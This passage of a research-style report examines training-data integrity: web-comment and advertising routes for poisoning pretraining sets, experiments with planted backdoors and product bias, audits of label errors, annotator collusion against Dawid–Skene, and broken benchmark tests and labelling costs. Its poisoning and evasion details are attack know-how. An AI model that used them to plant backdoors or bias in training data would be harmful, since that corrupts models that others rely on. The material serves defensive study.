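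Many attempts would fail, however, because a page that shows comments doesn't necessarily let strangers add one. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If that share applied to the main sample, the 190,000 pages would become about 820,000. This correction is rough because the two counts come from different samples, and it leaves out spam filters and moderators, which the simulation didn't test. The researchers did post comments automatically, but only on a private test site that accepted anonymous comments.

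Also, 250 comments would probably not have the same effect as 250 poisoned documents. The documents Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 38-word comment has around 50. Nobody has tested whether such short passages can plant the same backdoor.

Whether a page passes the filters seems to depend less on the comment's text than on the rest of the page. When the pages kept their original comments, 7.2% passed, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. Removing duplicate pages doesn't necessarily remove planted comments. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Dolma 3's compilers started from 252.6 billion documents and kept the most recent copy in each group of near-duplicates. A comment posted years after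 an article would therefore be in the copy they kept.

The researchers suggest that developers remove comment sections before extracting text, or treat pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy. Developers could also compare a page with an older copy and flag new comments. Removing all comments would be simplest, but it would also remove genuine discussions.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

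Automated exchanges let advertisers place material on many websites without the owners' individual approval, so Graf and colleagues tested advertisements as another route into training sets. They found over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty containers that a browser fills only when someone opens the page, and none contained a text advertisement.

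They then opened 10,000 pages in an automated browser that did load the advertisements. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents the surrounding page can't access, and the little text they recovered was Google's own suggested links or stray code. These advertisements therefore don't work for planting text. The test didn't cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner agrees to publish.

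Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | Pages tested | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
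| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 310 | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one product is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived rewriting 70% of the time, but without the trigger they no longer created a backdoor. Rewriting therefore defends well against odd strings of characters, including the gibberish that worked with 250 documents, but poorly against fluent opinions, as it did against the biased fine-tuning answers of Draganov and colleagues.

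### Training on planted opinions

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with poison that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. Because they added the poison directly, these runs measure only its effect once it is in the training set. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on clean examples of safe and helpful conversation.

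To measure the bias, they took pairs of answers that differed only in which competitor they favoured and counted how often a model gave the higher probability to the attacker's choice. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points at the lowest and highest poison rates, for poison written as a conversation with an assistant:

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
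|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect after fine-tuning and the two largest kept less than 15%. Poison without speaker labels, which is harder to filter out, worked almost as well before fine-tuning but left no measurable effect in the largest model afterwards. Each of the three pairs of competitors had only 20 test pairs, so a remaining difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

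Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% meant 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The larger number of poisoned tokens could explain why the effect at that rate grew with model size before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the largest models kept the smallest share of the effect, despite training on 11 to 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest model.

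An attacker who relies on comments would need about 10,000 of them, at the length used in the simulation, to supply the 520,000 tokens. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million random pages, and the effect would mostly disappear in fine-tuning. A triggered backdoor might last longer, but its text would have to survive any rewriting.

### Planted text in a real archive

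Some opponents of AI run websites designed to interfere with crawlers. "Tarpits" waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages, and a service called Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for the output of eight such sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites, 14 from Poison Fountain and the rest from tarpits. They found none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers.

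FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, contained at least one tarpit page. The researchers searched the parts that came from two 2025 crawls, in which Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from that tarpit. They found one, which is about what they expected, since 3% of the tarpit's archived pages had passed their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. The page was incoherent text, and there is no evidence that it affected any model.

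Zhang and colleagues also ran 968 text samples from Poison Fountain through reconstructions of three public filtering pipelines, which kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the samples. One rule about the form of words caused most of the rejections, and it rejected real technical documentation even more often. A filter for program code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories, although the researchers found errors in two thirds of the Poison Fountain code they checked by hand. These filters evidently test whether a document looks normal, so they can accept documents that contain errors.

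The same text was therefore about 500 times as likely to get through one public pipeline as another. This makes it risky to apply the 0.13% to a commercial model, because Graf and colleagues simulated only Dolma 3's pipeline. Companies that run their own crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep. A company that removes comments or rewrites every page could have a much lower rate. One whose crawler runs the scripts on each page would also collect comments that load only in a browser, so its rate could be higher. A simulation on saved public pages can't determine a particular company's rate, but the company could measure it by planting harmless, identifiable comments on websites whose owners agree and later searching its training data for them.

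## Audits of label errors and annotator disagreement

Anyone who searches a training set for deliberate errors will mostly find accidental ones. To limit the cost, auditors usually have a program pick out suspicious labels and pay people to check only those.

### Ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used datasets for label errors. They concentrated on test sets because researchers who worry about wrong labels in training data often assume the test labels are right.

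Their program flagged examples whose labels disagreed with the predictions of a trained model. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged example and chose between the given label, the model's alternative, both and neither. If fewer than three of the five saw the given label in the example, the researchers counted it as an error. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which have millions of examples, the workers checked random samples of the flagged ones.

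| Dataset | Content | Flagged labels that workers found wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |
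| 20news | Newsgroup messages | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the workers never saw the examples that the program had not flagged. To find out how much higher, experts examined one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class, 1,934 images in all, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. About 89% of all the images were unflagged, so their errors add roughly 14 percentage points and bring ImageNet's error rate to about 20%.

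More than half of those additional errors are images that show two things, while ImageNet allows only one label per image. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to the model's alternative class and not to the given one. ImageNet's error rate could therefore be nearer 6% or nearer 20%, depending partly on whether a photograph of a dog on a sofa counts as mislabelled when its label is "sofa".

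### How confident learning picks out suspicious labels

The program uses confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019). The method estimates, for each pair of classes, how many examples are labeled as one but belong to the other.

The auditor first splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them, and records the probability the model assigns to each class for every example in the fourth. The auditor then repeats this with each of the other parts held out, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that never trained on it. A network that trained on a wrong label can memorise it and then predict it with high confidence.

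Next, the auditor sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples labelled with it. An example counts as a dog if its probability for "dog" reaches the dog threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts as whichever of those classes has the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the auditor leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.4 for cows, and an image gets 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cow". It counts as a cow, although "dog" has the higher probability, because only the cow probability reaches its threshold.

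The auditor then scales the counts up to include the examples left out. In this invented dataset of 1,000 images, 400 have the label "dog", but only 300 of those reached a threshold, so the auditor multiplies each count in the "dog" row by 4/3. The arrows point from the raw count to the scaled one.

| Given label | Images | Estimated dogs | Estimated foxes | Estimated cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
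| Dog | 400 | 240 → 320 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 0 |
| Fox | 300 | 50 → 60 | 200 → 240 | 0 → 0 |
| Cow | 300 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 | 240 → 288 |

The entries where the given and estimated labels differ add up to 152, an error rate of about 15%. Under the simplified ranking method in MIT CSAIL's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, the auditor would flag the 80 images labelled "dog" with the highest probability of being foxes, then do the same for every other pair of classes.

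The proofs for confident learning assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. An attacker can easily violate this assumption, for example by giving the same wrong label to two thirds of the pictures of one breed of dog. The method would then tend to flag the breed's correct labels as errors.

Even without an attacker, the flagged labels may not be the ones that people would question. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two sets of labels on CIFAR-10 and found that they did not match well. In the audit, too, workers confirmed only a fifth of the flagged CIFAR-10 labels.

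### How corrections change the ranking of models

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and 13 CIFAR-10 models and found that correcting the labels hardly changed their rankings on the full test sets.

On the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels drastically changed the ranking of the 34 models. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Larger models apparently learn the annotators' habitual mistakes as well as the real classes, so they often predict the same wrong label as the test set.

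From these scores, Northcutt and colleagues calculated what would happen on a noisier test set. If N is the share of mislabelled images, a model's accuracy on the corrected labels is

accuracy = (1 − N) × accuracy on the other images + N × accuracy on the mislabelled images

In ImageNet, 2.9% of images are mislabelled, counting only those for which the workers agreed on a better label. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%. For the two models to tie at that level, ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images has to be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others.

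The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The noisier test sets are hypothetical, and a real one might contain different mistakes. The choice of images may also have favoured some models. The audit used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet labels, and an image entered the corrected group only if people agreed with that network's alternative label. This probably helped ResNet-50 rise from 20th to second on this group, and it may have helped the smaller ResNet too.

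### Three workers for every image

Compilers usually do some checking before they publish a dataset. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the labels annotators submit before anyone corrects them. They had Mechanical Turk workers relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, three workers per image, and published the results as CIFAR-10N. They blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not reject answers for disagreeing with the official labels.

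About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and 40% of the images had at least one wrong label. Taking the majority vote for each image lowered the error rate to 9%. The images are only 32 pixels square, so some are hard for anyone to recognise.

The three figures also show that the errors were not independent. If every worker had been equally likely to err on every image, about 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label, and majority voting would have left at most 8.3% wrong. Instead, the errors piled up on fewer images, where voting does less good. On about 240 images, all three workers chose the same wrong label. Workers picking wrong labels at random would have done that on about three. (Some of the 240 may be mistakes in the official labels.)

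Workers mostly confused classes that look alike. They mixed up trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, and when they mislabeled animals, they mostly chose other animals. They also chose "automobile" more readily than "truck" and "horse" more readily than "deer".

Errors also varied within a class. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups with similar features and compared how often each group received each wrong label. The rates differed clearly between groups, whereas artificial errors with the same average rates affected all five about equally. In a statistical test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 10⁻³⁶. That figure overstates the certainty because the test reused the same images ten times with small alterations, but the difference is clear without it. The loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues, which uses one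 error rate per class, can therefore only approximate human mistakes.

Human errors are also harder to learn from than artificial ones. In the hardest version of the dataset, the researchers used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one. A standard network trained on these labels reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% on the official labels. With artificial errors at the same class-to-class rates, its accuracy was nine points higher than with the human errors. Random errors mostly cancel out, but if people repeatedly label a certain kind of truck as an automobile, a network can learn to do the same. Some specialised training methods nearly closed the gap. DivideMix, which keeps suspect images but ignores their labels, reached 92.6% on the human labels and only 0.3 points more on the artificial ones.

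### Disagreement as information

For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues had one worker label each image and found that 40% of the labels differed from the official ones. Some of the differing labels were hardly mistakes. For example, several images with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and many workers labeled them "man".

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers have been too quick to treat disagreement between annotators as noise. She distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from variation, in which two or more labels are plausible. People will agree on whether a picture contains a bird, but may reasonably disagree on whether a comment is toxic. She cites a study of inferences from text in which at least 20% of the items showed plausible variation. A majority vote removes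 the minority's reading of these items, and discarding every item with low agreement wastes data and can make the model worse.

One alternative is to train on the whole spread of answers. If a share q of the annotators call a comment toxic and the model gives "toxic" a probability of p, the loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. A model trained on a 60–40 split learns to answer 60%, whereas after a majority vote it would learn to answer 100%. Plank also wants researchers to judge models against the spread of human answers, and to publish each annotator's labels separately. Separate labels would help a defender as well, because a majority vote hides who disagreed with whom.

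Her objection applies especially to preference data, where annotators often choose between two acceptable answers. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the annotators who produced its training data agreed about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

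An agreement rate alone is not enough to determine how many labels are wrong. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each annotator chooses it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and an agreement rate of 73% means that each is right 84% of the time. But the rate would be the same if there were no right answer and 84% of people preferred the same option in each comparison. The other 16% of labels are errors to correct in the first case, but accurate records of a minority's taste in the second. Plank acknowledges that telling errors from legitimate variation is an unsolved problem.

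### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

When a question has a right answer, developers can do better than counting every annotator's vote equally. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979, for patient records in which different clinicians had noted different answers to the same question. It estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together, without needing any answers known to be correct.

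Every annotator j gets a table πⱼ(k, l), the probability that j writes label l when the true class is k. The method starts by treating the majority label of each example as true and fills in the tables by counting how often each annotator departs from it. It then recalculates the probability of each possible true class from the tables and the labels lⱼ that the annotators gave:

probability of class k ∝ p(k) × Πⱼ πⱼ(k, lⱼ)

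where p(k) is how common class k is. The new probabilities give better tables, which give better probabilities, and the procedure repeats the two steps until the values settle.

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common, one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first writes "dog" and the other two write "cat". The odds in favour of "dog" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the probability that "dog" is correct is about 89%, even though most of the annotators wrote "cat".

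The multiplication in the formula is valid only if the annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. CIFAR-10N shows that honest annotators violate this assumption to some extent, and colluding annotators can exploit it. For example, three of five annotators might secretly agree to give the same wrong answer on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the right answer on the rest, while the two honest annotators are right 90% of the time. The three always form the majority, so the method starts by rating them 100% accurate. The honest pair match the majority on only 74% of the questions, so they look careless. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the method now uses the colluders' answers as the truth.

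Because the method gives the most influence to whoever has been most accurate so far, a patient annotator can get false labels accepted without accomplices. Someone who answers correctly 99% of the time and lies on the remaining 1% earns a rating of about 99%. When two honest annotators with ratings of 80% contradict one of these lies, the odds still favour the lie by 99 to 16. The method therefore works well against careless annotators, but not against someone who builds up a high rating in order to mislabel a few chosen examples.

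Developers can check annotators on hidden questions whose answers they already know. With twenty such questions, a developer would almost certainly catch someone who lies at random on a fifth of questions, but would have about an 82% chance of missing someone who lies at random on 1%. The developer would also miss almost anyone who lies only about one brand or politician.

### Annotators who use language models

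Annotators can also make the same mistakes without conspiring if they all ask the same chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

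The sample contained fewer than 50 summaries, and chatbots summarise well, so the rate doesn't apply to labelling images. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at about 30% for another summarising task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

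Both estimates describe 2023 chatbots. Current chatbots can also classify images and compare answers, which makes them useful to annotators for many more tasks, so the old estimates are a poor guide to present use.

Three annotators who paste answers from the same chatbot affect the Dawid–Skene method in the same way as three who collude. They agree even when they are wrong, and the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. A developer who pays for three human opinions may be getting the same chatbot's answer three times, along with the effects of any faults that someone has planted in the chatbot.

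### Tests and answer keys

Several audits in 2026 found frequent errors in the automatic tests and stored answers that replace labels in programming and mathematics.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The set was intended as a clean version of an older benchmark. OpenAI selected it from 1,699 problems in 2024, with three experts reviewing each one.

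For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked the ones they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

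The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of all 500. This selection also made overly lenient tests hard to find, because models can pass them with wrong solutions, which keeps those problems out of the sample. Lenient tests are the greater danger in training because they reward wrong answers.

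OpenAI next audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had been recommending instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five engineers per task independently reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

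This audit did look for lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 66% to 73%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so some of those passes would have to come from broken tasks, which suggests that leniency or memorisation plays a real part.

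Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes corrections to a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and people were to check the results. The revised version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly intact, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a commercial blog post, much as in the ImageNet audit.

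The three headline percentages come from very different samples:

| Benchmark | How the auditors chose what to examine | Found faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, those that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 | 16% or more |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public tasks, those that a filter flagged | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34%, or more |
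| FrontierMath | The whole set of 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

Experts had already vetted SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so expert review evidently misses a lot when the material is hard. Many of the faults were found only after models were good enough that their failures looked suspicious, or that they could do some of the checking themselves.

### Hiding among honest errors

Suppose a developer suspects an annotator of reversing some preference labels and has a trusted expert judge the same n comparisons. An honest annotator would differ from the expert on a share η of them. If the suspect reverses k answers chosen without regard to the expert's view, the expected number of differences rises by k(1 − 2η), because some reversals turn a disagreement into an agreement. Measured against the ordinary variation in an honest annotator's total, the increase is

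k(1 − 2η) / √(nη(1 − η))

standard deviations. With 1,000 comparisons and 30 reversed answers, this comes to 9.3 if honest people differ on 1% of the comparisons, and no one could miss it. If they differ on 27%, as Ouyang and colleagues' annotators did, it comes to about 1.0, and roughly one honest annotator in six would look at least as bad by chance. To reach three standard deviations at the same rate of reversal, the expert would have to judge about 100 comparisons in the first case and 9,300 in the second.

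Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that all honest annotators disagree with the expert equally often. In practice some are more careless or have unusual tastes, and no amount of rechecking can distinguish them from a saboteur by their total disagreements alone. Each suspicious label also has an innocent explanation. For example, a test that an engineer deliberately wrote to accept a wrong answer can pass for a mistake in a benchmark where reviewers have already found dozens of lenient tests.

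An attacker needs label errors in particular places, so a developer could check where the errors fall instead of how many there are. This check can miss an attacker who swaps classes that annotators already confuse. In CIFAR-10N, trucks labelled as frogs would stand out, but trucks labelled as automobiles would be lost among thousands of honest mistakes. Dey and Islam's best filter had difficulty separating malicious labels from honest errors when the attacker relabelled dogs as cats.

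## Financial records and estimates of what human labelling costs

Before turning to Mechanical Turk, ImageNet's compilers estimated how long the labelling would take. They planned for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, and wanted about three people to check every picture. One person checking two pictures a second without a break would need 19 years, according to *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017). At 2,000 working hours a year, the same work would take 83 years, or about 28 years for each pass through the pictures.

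### How ImageNet combined its votes

Most of this work consisted of rejecting pictures, because only about 10% of image-search results showed what the searcher had asked for. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe the procedure. Workers saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category, and marked the ones that contained it. For each category, at least ten people first voted on every picture in a random sample. From these votes the compilers calculated how likely a picture was to be right after any given split. They then collected votes on each remaining picture only until that probability reached a fixed threshold. These are some of their values for two categories:

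| Votes for | Votes against | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.95, two votes would be enough to accept a picture as a cat, but three would not be enough to accept one as a Burmese cat. The scheme uses the money saved on easy pictures to pay for more votes on hard ones.

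A separate group of people then checked pictures from 80 categories and judged 99.7% of them correct on average. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports the same precision for the smaller set that became the standard benchmark, after a check that found five errors. Northcutt and colleagues later estimated that at least 5.83% of the benchmark's labels were wrong. Part of the gap may come from how the question was asked. Someone who sees a Siamese cat next to a definition of a Burmese cat may well accept it. Workers in the later audit also saw an alternative label.

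The 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers came from 167 countries and finished in 2010, and the collection reached about 15 million pictures. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reported that Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, and that AI developers now tend to use specialised firms with vetted experts. A month later, TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* gave September 30 as the closing date for the service, which had once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks.

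### Where the Mercor figures come from

Mercor, one of the specialised firms, began in 2023 as a hiring platform and now recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and others to write and grade training examples. Its accounts are the most detailed recent evidence of what model developers pay for human judgment, but nearly all the press coverage is based on a few statements from the company.

The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, based on financial documents its reporters saw. This was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. Makers of large AI models supplied about 91% of the half-year total, or $559 million. Mercor is a private company, and the reports don't indicate that an auditor has checked these figures.

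Gross revenue includes money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, puts their share at about two-thirds, or roughly $410 million of the $614 million. It also gives gross margins of about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026. A margin of 33% leaves 67% for direct costs, so the two-thirds share and the 33% margin probably express the same fact. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives the contractors' share as 60% to 70%. The Chinese summary wrongly calls the 70% increase year-on-year, when the comparison was between six months of 2026 and all of 2025.

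The larger figures in later headlines are annualised. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed a rate of $2 billion a year in July, despite a security breach in March that led Meta to suspend its work with the firm. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that in November he claimed a rate of $3 billion and gross sales of $250 million in the latest month. The $3 billion is that month's sales multiplied by twelve, and the company had not taken in that much in any year.

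Mercor also says that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That would be about $1.5 billion a year, or two-thirds of $2.2 billion, which fits the rate claimed in July. The figures are consistent, but this is not independent confirmation because they all came from Mercor. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, and they presumably saw fuller accounts.

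### What an hour of expert judgment costs

Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These rates are a poor guide to average pay. If Mercor pays 30,000 people a total of $4 million a day, each gets an average of about $133, which is 20 minutes of an attorney's time at the advertised rate or a little over an hour of an engineer's. Most contractors must therefore work short hours, earn much less than the advertised rates, or both.

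Labels had started to become expensive before 2026. In Goldman (2024), *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, the head of one start-up recalls moving within a couple of years from data at "middle-school" level to data that only experts could produce. The head of another, which was building a training tool for carers of people with dementia, said his labelling costs had risen 40% in a year. The head of the labelling-software company Snorkel AI claimed that data work can take up 80% of a corporate customer's AI budget. These anecdotes come from people who buy labels or sell ways to avoid buying them, so they are better evidence that costs rose than of how much they rose.

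Expert rates also affect the cost of checking annotators' work. Catching an annotator who reverses 3% of preference labels could require a trusted expert to judge about 9,300 comparisons, if honest people disagree as often as Ouyang and colleagues' annotators did. At 50 comparisons an hour, this would take 186 hours. An expert paid $400 an hour would receive about $74,000, and a firm that keeps a third of what it bills would charge about $112,000. This estimate covers only one annotator, and comparing two legal arguments probably takes longer than the 72 seconds assumed here.

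### Whether data or computing costs more

Developers' labelling budgets limit how much they can spend on checking, so it would help to know how large those budgets are compared with the rest of their spending. Three well-known estimates appear to conflict.

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, found that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train six models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. They measured the cost of data by adding up the 2024 revenue of large labelling firms, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated that data costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that computing for research was the largest part of total spending at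 each of the three developers it examined.

| Estimate | Cost of data | Cost of computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | 2024 revenue of labelling firms | Final training runs of six models | Data cost 3.1 times as much |
| Kandpal and Raffel | Hypothetical wages for writing the training text | Training of each of 64 models, with staff pay for some | Data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much |
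| Epoch AI | No separate figure | All research computing at three companies | Computing was 42% to 59% of expenses |

Zhu and Kang count only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, generating artificial data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million of about $5 billion. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods, were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

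Multiplying the ratio of 3.1 by these shares gives a rough cost for human data of 30% of the cost of research computing at OpenAI's share, 38% at Z.ai's and 70% at MiniMax's. The estimates by Zhu and Kang and by Epoch AI can both be right, because labels can cost several times as much as the final training run and still cost less than research computing as a whole.

Epoch AI's spending table supports this from the other direction, although it has no line for human data:

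| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The third row includes salaries, rent and marketing, and it must also include purchases of human data unless a company booked them as computing. Even if the entire row had been spent on human data, all three companies would have spent less on it than on research computing. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from documents that both companies had to publish before selling shares in Hong Kong. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

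Zhu and Kang's comparison has other weaknesses. The revenue it uses includes labelling firms' work for customers unconnected to the six models, which makes the ratio too high, but leaves out annotators whom developers employ directly, which makes it too low. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor. Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024, so the firms' total revenue could have grown 88-fold only if they had together earned at most a few tens of millions of dollars in 2023. That seems unlikely, and the 88-fold figure may be an average of the firms' separate growth rates.

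They add two cases that assume each human-made training example costs $100. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing in its reinforcement learning stage, so the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. This conclusion is not very sensitive to the assumed price, because data would cost more than computing in this case at any price above $3.57 an example, which a lawyer at $400 an hour earns in 32 seconds. The conclusion would not hold if another model produced most of the examples, or if the developers collected them from existing sources.

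### A bill that nobody paid

Developers have paid almost none of the people who wrote the web text used in pretraining, though some publishers and social media platforms have sold licences. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to have people write the same amount of text from scratch.

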